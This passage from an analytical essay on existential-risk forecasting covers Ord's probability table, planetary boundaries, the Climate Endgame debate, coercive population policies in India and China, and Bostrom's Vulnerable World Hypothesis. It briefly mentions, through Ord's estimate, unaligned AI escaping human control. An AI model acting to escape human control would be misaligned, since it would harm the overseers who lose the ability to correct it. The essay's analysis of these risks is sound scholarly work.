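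Ord treats the loss of species the same way. The usual example is pollination, and he cites an estimate that losing honeybees and all other pollinators would cut world crop production by 3 to 8 percent. He calls such a loss a tragedy and a crisis, but sees no reason to think it is an existential risk.

Ord answers the failure of the 1970s forecasts by finding their false premises and checking whether the remaining worries depend on them. He still takes the dangers one at a time, as Bostrom did, although the substitutes compete for the same inputs. Desalination, recycling and synthetic fertiliser all need energy, and a world losing several resources at once would need all three.

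### From dates to probabilities

In his 2003 book, published in America as *Our Final Hour*, Rees put the odds at no better than 50-50 that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. This estimate, the field's most quoted probability, is about civilisation, not the species. He later said that he had never expected humanity to wipe itself out, only to suffer severe setbacks, and that his British title, *Our Final Century*, had ended in a question mark until the publisher removed it. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, his review of the book, Tickell doubted the odds because he had more faith in human ingenuity. Julian Simon had also appealed to human ingenuity in answering Ehrlich.

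No event before 2100 can refute Rees's estimate, and few could even count against it. A 50 percent chance over 97 years is about 0.7 percent a year, which gives civilisation about an 85 percent chance of reaching the end of 2026. Its survival almost to that date therefore tells us very little about whether the estimate is right.

But Rees did make one prediction like Ehrlich's, betting that bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. Covid-19 killed more than a million people, so the result depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory, which nobody has settled.

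Ord gives a table of probabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he returned to the four largest topics, and the last column here comes from that talk.

| Danger | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Change by 2024, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Not reviewed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
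| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not reviewed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

These are Ord's own judgements, and he warns readers not to treat them as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained the figure for AI as a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that we then lose control of our future. For pandemics he relies on softer evidence, such as the record of germs escaping from laboratories and the spread of cheap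 methods. Since he knows of no resource whose loss would be fatal, the 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage must be largely an allowance for something he has missed.

Replacing dates with probabilities protects a forecaster from being proved wrong, whether or not the reasoning behind the number is good. If the Ehrlichs had given mass famine a 30 percent chance, nobody could have called them refuted in 1980, but their book would have had the same faults. But Ord also allows for the chance that people will respond to the dangers, whereas the Ehrlichs had ruled out in advance that any crash programme could work. He says his figures would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

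Ord also changed his mind about climate change for reasons that others can check. Emissions are no longer on the worst of the standard paths, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Ord points out that people caused the first improvement by cutting emissions, whereas the second showed that the risk had always been lower than scientists feared. Defenders of old warnings often fail to distinguish the two when they credit a warning with preventing the disaster.

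Yet Ord had rounded most of his published estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none shifted far enough between the writing of the book and the talk to need changing, despite a pandemic, a war in Ukraine that brought nuclear powers closer to conflict, and a new race among the largest technology companies to build AI. Estimates this coarse reflect little except very large changes of opinion. Keeping score in Posner's way would mean checking the inputs instead, such as the emissions path or the size of the arsenals.

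### From scarcity to technology

Rees, Posner and Ord all expect the worst dangers to come from inventions. In his 2014 lecture Rees gave two reasons to expect setbacks, pressure on ecosystems and, "most important of all", new technology. His 2003 book has one chapter on human threats to the Earth's environment and several on terror, error and the control of science. Grayling, reviewing it in *Apocalypse Now*, was relieved that it was not "another futurological diatribe". Rees still worried about population. CSER, the Cambridge centre he co-founded, has posted a passage from his Sunday Times interview about *On the Future*, and the first reason he gives there for expecting a bumpy century is that there are more of us. His worst nightmare, which combines the two worries, is an "eco-fanatic" who has the skills to make a virus and believes that the planet has a few billion people too many.

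Posner set biodiversity loss aside as too small to count as a catastrophe. According to Parson, Posner also judged the warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C that scientists then projected for 2100 too small to justify the cost of stopping it. He feared abrupt changes, such as the loss of a major ice sheet. The New York Review of Books contrasted him with the geographer Jared Diamond, who held that societies collapse gradually by misusing their resources.

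There is a good argument for this shift. When a resource becomes scarce, its rising price warns people. No price rises as the danger from an engineered virus grows, and its release might be the first sign anyone notices. So the mechanism that made Ehrlich's forecasts fail would not necessarily make these fail. Advances in biology also make it cheaper to misuse, so the ingenuity Simon relied on creates part of the danger.

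Technology also supplies part of the defence. Ord recalls that experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. He is also hopeful about sequencing methods that could detect an unknown germ in waste water, and about cleaner indoor air, because neither helps an attacker.

After this shift, Rees, Posner and Ord still extrapolate. They assume that biotechnology and AI will keep becoming more powerful and more widely available, which is a forecast from a trend, though they have a theory of what drives it. They also move to subjects with less evidence, because there are records of past famines but no engineered pandemic has ever threatened the species. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, argues that Ord puts the risks from AI and engineered pandemics far too high. Those two risks make up most of Ord's one-in-six total,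 so the dispute affects it much more than anything he says about soil or water.

### The environment as a risk factor

Ord leaves the environment another way to matter. Public-health researchers count smoking as a risk factor, although the death certificate says heart disease. In the same way, Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of catastrophe by some other route. To measure one, he compares the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were at its lowest possible level:

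*P*(catastrophe | factor as it is now) − *P*(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war could raise existential risk without killing everyone, because it would speed up work on new weapons and destroy the trust that governments need to control them. He guesses that the prospect of it adds a percentage point or more to existential risk this century, at least ten times his estimate of the direct risk from either nuclear war or climate change.

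Climate change and other environmental damage can also be risk factors, for example by setting countries against each other. Ord's table does not show how much they add in this way. If ending all environmental stress would cut his total risk of one in six by a twentieth, for example, that stress would account for about 0.8 percentage points, four times the combined 0.2 points that Ord gives the two directly.

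Treating environmental harm as a risk factor for other disasters fixes a fault in Bostrom's lists, where an ecological crisis that led to nuclear war would appear only under nuclear war. It is a less satisfying response to the failed forecasts of the 1970s. Ehrlich said that overpopulation would kill people directly, and he was wrong. The claim that environmental harm makes other disasters somewhat likelier is hard to prove wrong, since almost anything bad makes other bad things likelier. It needs evidence that the links exist and are strong.

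The limited evidence points in both directions. Rees attributes modern famines to conflict and poor distribution, so war often causes hunger rather than the reverse. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked a panel of experts how much climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century, and their estimates ranged from 3 to 20 percent of the risk. That is a real effect on civil wars, but nobody knows whether it extends to wars between nuclear powers.

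Ord recommends more research on whether any kind of resource depletion poses an existential risk. For now, a reader who set priorities by his table alone would give the environment about a fiftieth of the priority of AI. If the invented figure of 0.8 points were right, that share would rise to about a tenth.

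## The return of ecological limits: planetary boundaries in catastrophic-risk research

Some researchers in Ord's field doubt that a table of separate dangers can show how much the environment matters. They think a civilisation is more likely to fail through several linked breakdowns than through one overwhelming disaster. From about 2014 they brought ecological limits back into existential-risk studies, borrowing mainly from Earth scientists' planetary boundaries framework.

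### Nine boundaries

In 2009 the Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues listed nine processes that help keep the Earth in the stable state in which people developed farming and cities. The current list is climate change, biodiversity loss, land clearing, disruption of fresh water, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics, ocean acidification, thinning of the ozone layer, and aerosols (fine particles in the air). For most of these processes, the team set a limit on a measurable quantity. They called the region inside all the limits a "safe operating space" for humanity.

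A threshold is the point at which a system shifts into another state, for instance when an ice sheet begins an irreversible collapse. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, so the team put each boundary at the cautious end of the plausible range. For carbon dioxide they chose 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s. The concentration is now nearly 430, which increases the danger but does not mean the ice sheets are already lost.

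Caesar and Rockström (2026) and some sixty other scientists published the latest assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, in September. Seven of the nine processes are now beyond their boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate, biodiversity, nitrogen and phosphorus, and novel entities. According to *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026), all seven are at their worst recorded levels, and only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade.

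In 2009 the count of crossed boundaries was three, but part of the rise since then comes from changes in measurement. The original team set no limit for novel entities, and later teams redefined the limits for land and fresh water. Carbon dioxide and ocean acidity are better evidence of a real decline because scientists have measured them in much the same way throughout.

### Baum and Handoh's two thresholds

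The boundaries describe the state of the planet but give little indication of how many people would die if a threshold were crossed. Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh addressed this gap in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014). They proposed a threshold for humanity, beyond which people would suffer abrupt or irreversible harm, perhaps with a much smaller population and a lower level of development, or might even die out. How far conditions can worsen before that happens depends on resilience, people's ability to adapt to changes in the systems around them.

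They also replaced the fixed boundary with a probability. Baum (2014), in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains that 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide cannot guarantee safety, so society should decide what chance of crossing the threshold it will accept and set the boundary accordingly. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists' beliefs about a climate threshold follow a bell curve centred on 450 parts per million with a standard deviation of 50. The chance that the threshold lies below 350 is then about 2 percent, and below 430 about 34 percent. A society willing to accept 5 percent would set its boundary at about 368.

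If carbon dioxide at 430 parts per million had a 34 percent chance of pushing the planet over its threshold, and crossing that threshold had a one-in-ten chance of pushing humanity over its own, the risk to humanity would be about 3.4 percent. Baum and Handoh used phosphorus as their example. Ord asked whether farmers might run out of it, while Baum and Handoh considered what happens when too much of it washes into the sea. It feeds algae, whose decay uses up oxygen, and in the worst case most ocean life would suffocate. Baum thinks civilisation might get by even without any seafood, so even an enormous loss for nature might not be a catastrophe for people. He also thinks such an event probably could not occur for thousands of years.

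Few people have developed the framework further. Beard and Torres call it important but say that researchers have applied it only informally. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), combines high or low catastrophic risk with crossed or uncrossed boundaries to make four scenarios, one of them named "Global Collapse". It does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

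### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers also changed how they looked for dangers. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that the field studied disasters with a single origin and a direct path to harm. Lauta and his co-authors work on law and policy, and they took a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

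A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that allows the hazard to cause harm, and exposure is the contact between the two. For example, an earthquake is dangerous only where buildings stand in an earthquake zone and cannot withstand the shaking.

Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it is still useful for comparing ways to reduce risk. A huge volcanic eruption, a new crop disease or soot from a nuclear war could ruin the world's harvests. If emergency food supplies halved the deaths from any ruined harvest, they would do as much good as halving the chance of each hazard. A researcher who studied each hazard separately could easily miss this.

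Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food. Others come from omission (no defence against asteroids), negligence (reliance on a few staple crops) or deliberate choice (missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false). Liu and colleagues also include social norms that favour high fertility and "unsustainable population growth". Overpopulation, which had no entry in Bostrom's lists, thus returned to the field as a weakness that could make other disasters worse, even though fertility was falling almost everywhere.

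In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge asked how a local failure becomes a global one. In Beard and Torres's summary, a failure can spread physically, as soot does in the upper atmosphere; through human networks, such as trade; or by copying itself, as a virus does.

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic risk or existential risk and grouped them by shared references. The number published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, climate change is a close second, and a group of papers on food security and resilience starts in 2015. The method misses climate research that uses neither term, which is probably most climate research. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* finds that people who study planetary boundaries and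 people who study catastrophic risks seldom engage with each other's work.

### How a bad maize harvest spreads

Maize shows how a fairly small loss can grow as it passes through trade. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance that the four leading maize regions lose more than 10 percent of their production in the same year at 7 percent a year with 2 °C of warming and 86 percent with 4 °C. It says these regions account for 87 percent of the world's production, but the study behind the figures (Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues, 2018) gives this as their share of exports. The difference matters because only about a sixth of the world's maize is exported.

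In round numbers, the four largest exporters grow 600 million of the world's 1,200 million tons and sell 175 million abroad. A 10 percent loss removes 60 million tons, which is 5 percent of the world's maize. If people in the four countries go on using as much as before, exports bear the whole loss:

175 − 60 = 115 million tons

If a group of exporters ships a third less maize, a country that buys half its maize from them loses about a sixth of its supply and has to outbid other importers for what remains. If one of them also bans exports to keep prices down at home, the shortage elsewhere gets worse. Something like this happened in 2007 and 2008, when India, Vietnam and others restricted rice exports. The price of rice roughly tripled within months, although no major harvest had failed.

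Kemp and colleagues mapped the places where the average yearly temperature would exceed 29 °C around 2070 under a scenario of high emissions and population growth. About two billion people would live there, compared with 30 million in such heat today, and many of the states concerned are already politically fragile. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. A food crisis in a nuclear-armed state could conceivably lead to a war whose soot would ruin harvests everywhere, including in countries that import no food.

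Any of these steps might not happen. American distillers turn more than 130 million tons of maize into fuel a year, so pausing production would more than cover the missing 60 million tons, even allowing for the animal feed they make as a by-product. The 86 percent figure also depends on plant breeders making no progress on heat tolerance. That assumption resembles the Ehrlichs' about famine and is unlikely to hold over the decades that 4 °C of warming would take. But breeding might not keep pace, and governments do not always act sensibly in a shortage, as with the rice bans. Kemp and colleagues therefore count people's response as a fourth part of risk, alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

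### Climate Endgame

Kemp is a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His ten co-authors on *Climate Endgame* include Rockström and four others who co-wrote the 2009 paper on planetary boundaries, so by 2022 the two groups had partly merged. *Climate Endgame* proposed a research programme on long-term extreme climate states, how warming could cause mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that would combine these with other dangers. It also called for a special report on catastrophic climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

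"Climate Endgame" argues that scientists have neglected the worst cases because the Paris Agreement's targets drew research towards 1.5 and 2 °C, because climate scientists dislike seeming alarmist and the IPCC's consensus process reinforces their caution, and because interacting risks are harder to study. It cites word counts showing that IPCC reports mention warming of 3 °C or above less often than its likelihood would justify, and a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 discussed extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict in any detail.

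"Climate Endgame" (2022) gives four reasons for concern. Changes in climate played a role in the collapse of earlier societies and in each of the five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off wars, epidemics or other disasters. It could also strain many systems at once until they fail together. Finally, it could leave humanity unable to recover from another catastrophe, as Bostrom feared resource depletion would. The paper calls this last danger a latent risk, meaning one that does little harm until conditions change.

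They put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 4.5 °C at 18 percent, which looks too high. The IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C leaves only about 17 percent for everything above 4 °C, if the chances above and below the range are equal.

### The charge of alarmism

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study the worst cases but denied that they had neglected them. The most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent IPCC reports. Under a more plausible high-emissions path, the world would warm by 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100, and economic damage would be 2 to 15 percent of world output. If income per head would otherwise have doubled by then,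 a 15 percent loss would still leave people 70 percent richer than today.

They also warned that new talk of apocalypse could support despotism again. Forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s had helped to justify forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried instead that such talk could cause hopelessness. They wanted research that helps communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people prepare and cut emissions.

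Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make their best point in *Reply to Burgess et al*, where they argue that their critics confused high warming with catastrophe, since a fragile society might collapse after moderate warming. Economic projections do not settle the matter, because many of the models behind them assume a rate of growth and then subtract climate damage, so they can hardly show a collapse.

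Their arithmetic is less convincing. They name five layers of risk, namely emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions, and suppose that each has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe somewhere is then

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 percent

This calculation assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But emissions harm people only if the climate responds and societies cannot cope. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, and the layers were independent, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The true structure lies somewhere between these two cases, and it affects the answer far more than the assumed 1 percent does. Kemp and colleagues say that the layers are not independent, which would make a failure of all five much more likely than one in ten billion.

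They also pointed out that research on nuclear winter had helped disarmament without leading to dictatorship. That is fair, although later studies moderated the most extreme early predictions of nuclear winter. To guard against despotism, they proposed that citizens deliberate on how to respond to extreme risks. Another critic, the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman, complained that Kemp, Xu and colleagues had used the idea of planetary boundaries uncritically, which they rejected in *Reply to Kelman* (2022). One of his concerns seems justified for some of the nine boundaries. UNEP/GRID's *Planetary Boundary* notes that scientists usually regard nitrogen and phosphorus pollution as regional problems, so a single global threshold for them is doubtful.

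### Old and new models of limits

The newer work resembles World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, in treating population, the economy and the environment as parts of one system with feedbacks. The text of *Climate Endgame* does not mention World3, but Baum places research on planetary boundaries in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) say that World3 does "a remarkably good job" of reproducing the world's resource use and pollution since the early 1970s. They think it may be an exception among global models, most of which represent people poorly, but they point out that it lacks any account of how social and technical structures emerge and change. One of them, Will Steffen, later co-wrote *Climate Endgame*.

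The newer authors mostly avoid the assumption that use runs down a fixed stock, which undermined the table of minerals. The nine boundaries concern the Earth's ability to absorb what people do to it, which usually has no price, and none is a stock of ore or oil. A boundary on pollution also doesn't cap output, because people can produce more while polluting less. When manufacturers replaced the gases that harmed the ozone layer, for example, people kept buying refrigerators. But the boundaries themselves are fixed, as was the heat tolerance of maize in the study that Kemp and colleagues used.

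The World3 model used by Meadows and colleagues produces curves that others can compare with data. By contrast, the main diagram of global collapse in *Climate Endgame* uses arrows to show which problems make others worse, without giving sizes or dates. Forrester's successors use the same kind of diagram as a first sketch before they write any equations.

### Scale or permanence

Many researchers doubt that such cascades could end in human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, like Ord, thinks the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity makes catastrophic warming less likely, though it does not rule out some extremes. Another reason for doubt is that a breakdown in trade hurts people in proportion to how much they depend on trade, so it would do least harm to remote communities that grow their own food. Soot and viruses can reach those communities, which is why the cascades most likely to kill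 everyone include a war or an epidemic.

Studies of past collapses do not settle whether people would recover from a worldwide one. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp examined more than 400 societies over 5,000 years and found that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. He argues, however, that a global collapse would be far worse, because of nuclear weapons and because most people now depend on industrial supply chains. The historical record shows how states end and how long they last, but every collapse in it was regional, with functioning societies elsewhere.

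Part of the dispute is about definitions. Kemp and colleagues reject the usual definition of existential risk because it depends on humanity's potential, which they call "deeply ambiguous". They define catastrophes by deaths, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They call the loss of a tenth of the world's population (about 830 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive) a "decimation", and the loss of a quarter (about 2.1 billion) a global catastrophe. They admit that these thresholds are partly arbitrary.

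| Outcome | Bostrom's definition of 2002 | Kemp and colleagues' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Famine kills 900 million; full recovery in a century | Endurable | Global decimation |
| Linked failures kill 2.5 billion; full recovery in three centuries | Endurable | Global catastrophe |
| Nobody dies early, but invention stops for ever | Existential | No category |
| Everyone dies | Existential | Extinction |

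The two sides agree only on the last row. Someone who ranks dangers by permanence can accept everything Kemp and colleagues say about harvests and trade and still rank those dangers low, while someone who ranks by deaths can rank a cascade high without showing that it could kill everyone.

Redefining the field does not remove the whole disagreement. Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid and dispute only the routes that lead there. They therefore need evidence that slow, linked failures can end in extinction or permanent collapse, but so far they have mostly shown that such routes are possible. Kemp and colleagues allow for a weaker claim, calling something an extinction threat if it contributes plausibly and significantly to total extinction risk, which is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. Warming could meet that definition by making wars more likely, provided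 that someone can show the increase is more than trivial.

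## Emergency powers: population control and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie were referring to real events when they warned that talk of apocalypse can support despotism. In the 1970s and 1980s the governments of India and China forced millions of people to accept sterilisation or abortion, and many critics blame forecasts of overpopulation. This is a more serious charge than inaccuracy, since a false forecast does little harm if nobody acts on it. It matters for existential-risk studies because Nick Bostrom has also described dangers that could justify extreme measures. In 2002 he wrote of force against other countries, and in 2019 of constant surveillance of everyone.

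### What the Ehrlichs proposed

In *The Population Bomb*, the Ehrlichs called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Paul Ehrlich believed they would, according to Nater (2026) in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*. Nater's article was written for Population Connection, a campaign group Ehrlich co-founded. Ehrlich also supported tax penalties for large families and wanted rich countries to withhold aid from poor ones that did not limit their growth.

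The most notorious passage concerns India, whose health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. "Coercion?" he wrote. "Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." Nater regrets the passage and knows of no occasion when Ehrlich publicly retracted it.

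Ehrlich's case for compulsion fitted badly with his forecast. If hundreds of millions of people were going to starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, sterilising men in 1968 could not save them. It could only reduce the famines of later decades, about which he knew even less.

### India's emergency

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay championed sterilisation. State governments set quotas, officials withheld pay or ration cards from men who refused, and police rounded up people for surgery. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* (2026) puts the number of men sterilised in one year at about 6 million. Counting women, the official total for 1976–77 was about 8.3 million, three times the previous year's. An official inquiry later reported more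 than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and the yearly total fell below one million.

The Washington Examiner traces the campaign to Ehrlich's book but gives no evidence for the link. India had made family planning government policy in 1952, sixteen years before the book came out, and the plan Ehrlich praised was an Indian minister's. A broader charge of foreign influence is easier to defend. American officials and international lenders also feared overpopulation and had been pressing India to cut births since the mid-1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson made food aid partly conditional on it. But that pressure had lasted a decade without producing anything like the mass round-ups of 1976. Those began when the government no longer had to answer to courts, newspapers or voters, and ended when it had to again.

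### The missile scientist

The link between the forecasters and the policy is much clearer in China, where it runs through Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist and specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. At a 1978 congress of control engineers in Helsinki, Song learned of the modelling behind *The Limits to Growth* and the Club of Rome's second report, *Mankind at the Turning Point*. Western critics had already attacked these models, as White points out in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (2016), but Song went home and used similar techniques on China.

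An engineer steers a missile to its target by adjusting the thrust. Song treated the population in much the same way, with the birth rate in place of thrust. The fastest way to reach a target population size is usually to hold the birth rate at the lowest level allowed until the target is near. This calculation leaves out the hardship for families unless someone adds it.

Deng Xiaoping's government supplied the target, an output of $1,000 a head by 2000, later reduced to $800. Deng had inherited a very poor country and wanted to secure his legitimacy by raising living standards, according to Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme. In 1979 a group of leading scientists announced that meeting the target required a population of no more than 1.2 billion, and hence one child per couple. In September 1980 the leadership published an open letter to Communist Party members, warning that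 the population would reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century if it took no action.

The figure of 1.5 billion people in 2000 is hard to justify. To reach it from about 980 million in 1980, the population had to grow by about 2.1 percent a year, but growth had already fallen from 2.5 percent in 1970 to 1.57 percent in 1975. A large young generation was about to have children, which would have raised the rate for a while, but hardly to 2.1 percent for twenty years. Song's most alarming projection, of more than four billion people by 2080, assumed three children per woman for a century, although fertility had halved in the previous ten years. That assumption does produce the projected total. Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman, so each generation would be about 1.43 times the size of the last, and four generations would multiply the population by about 4.2.

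China had about 1.27 billion people in 2000, 70 million over its population cap, and still exceeded its income goal. With the same total output, 70 million extra people lower output per head by only about 5 percent, and the economic reforms had a far larger effect.

### How much the Club of Rome explains

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh did most of the research on Song's role. Greenhalgh (2003) argued in *Population and Development Review* that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, in particular from the Club of Rome. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song "boldly and arbitrarily" altered that work and persuaded the leadership that his solution was the only way out. The change was large, because Meadows and colleagues had made population level off in their model by assuming an average of two children per family worldwide, without compulsion.

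*Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, a post on the Seneca Effect blog, questions whether China took the idea from the Club of Rome and finds that one popular version of the story was copied almost word for word from Greenhalgh. The copying is a good reason not to count retellings as separate evidence, but it does not refute her account. She drew on conversations with Chinese insiders, and Song later wrote of his excitement at discovering such studies in Helsinki. Her explanation also goes beyond Song's personal influence, since her 2008 book *Just One Child* argues that after Mao the regime had to embrace science to survive, which gave Song, an eminent missile engineer, unusual authority.

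Compulsion predated Song's modelling. Whyte, Wang and Cai, in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), date it to the campaign for "later, longer, fewer" births after 1970, when local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those pregnant without permission to have abortions.

| Operations in China (millions) | 1971 | 1973 | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female sterilisations | 1.74 | 2.95 | 2.51 | 5.29 |
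| Induced abortions | 3.91 | 5.11 | 5.39 | 7.86 |

The worst year was 1983, after the one-child limit was introduced. A campaign against third births quadrupled the number of tubal ligations, and doctors sterilised about 20 million people in all. Local officials had targets to meet, and many of the women sterilised had finished having children and were already using reliable contraception.

Song probably helped to lower the limit from two children to one, and to present that number as a scientific necessity. White emphasises other causes for the rest of the policy, including socialist planning, which gave officials quotas for births as it did for steel, and Premier Zhou Enlai's admiration for Japan's falling birth rate. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic, argued at the time for allowing two children, spaced far apart. Officials later let Yicheng county try this, and its population grew more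 slowly than China's.

The government's main defence was that its programme had prevented 400 million births since 1970. Its statisticians got the number by extending the 1950–1970 birth-rate trend to 1998 and comparing the result with the actual rate. This is the kind of naïve extrapolation Posner found in Ehrlich. Whyte and colleagues reply that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, and that economic development explains most of the rest. Breakthrough Journal blames Ehrlich for inspiring the policy but offers no evidence, and Greenhalgh points to the Club of Rome instead.

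### Pre-emptive force

Bostrom's 2002 paper considers what a country should do if a treaty fails. He supposes that a leading laboratory has achieved the nanotechnology Drexler predicted, that designs for its dangerous self-copying machines are already on the internet, and that other laboratories are close behind. A defence would be much harder to build than the machines. The responsible countries would agree to limit the technology and monitor one another. If a country refused, they would try persuasion and pressure, then threats, and finally force. Bostrom would treat a country's decision to go ahead without regulation as "an act of aggression", even if it had attacked nobody.

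Bostrom adds that the force should be no greater than the danger requires, and that it may be right to compensate the people of the attacked country, most of whom would bear little blame. But he writes that waiting for a demonstration of the danger is "decidedly not an option", because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. Governments would therefore have to attack based on a forecast. A year after the paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Bostrom's example leaves out that kind of error, because everyone in it knows what the other laboratories can do.

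### The urn of inventions

Seventeen years later, Bostrom (2019) generalised the example in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

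Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a state can readily produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and any student might eventually have worked it out. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, so people would have kept destroying cities until civilisation was too poor to make the parts.

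Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") willing to destroy everything even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom chose this threshold, well short of existential catastrophe, because a disaster of that size would already justify drastic measures.

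| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states, each afraid of the others | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than ours | Great numbers of people, each doing a little harm for ordinary reasons | Regulation, with global governance to make every state join in |
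| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | Careful people who misjudge the risk | Better risk assessment, which helps only a little |

### From the urn to the camera

Bostrom considers two gentler responses before he turns to policing and global governance. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and, by his definition, an existential catastrophe, although he favours holding back particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Changing people's motives would do little against the first type of vulnerability. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the group would number about 8,300 today. Only some 600 cities have more than a million inhabitants, so halving the group would still leave several people for each city.

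He estimates that halving them would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, and one can see roughly why. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, everyone alive, or some number in between, a range of about four powers of ten. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of attackers matters only when the weapon's strength happens to fall in a narrow band:

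log₁₀ 2 / 4 ≈ 0.3 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percent

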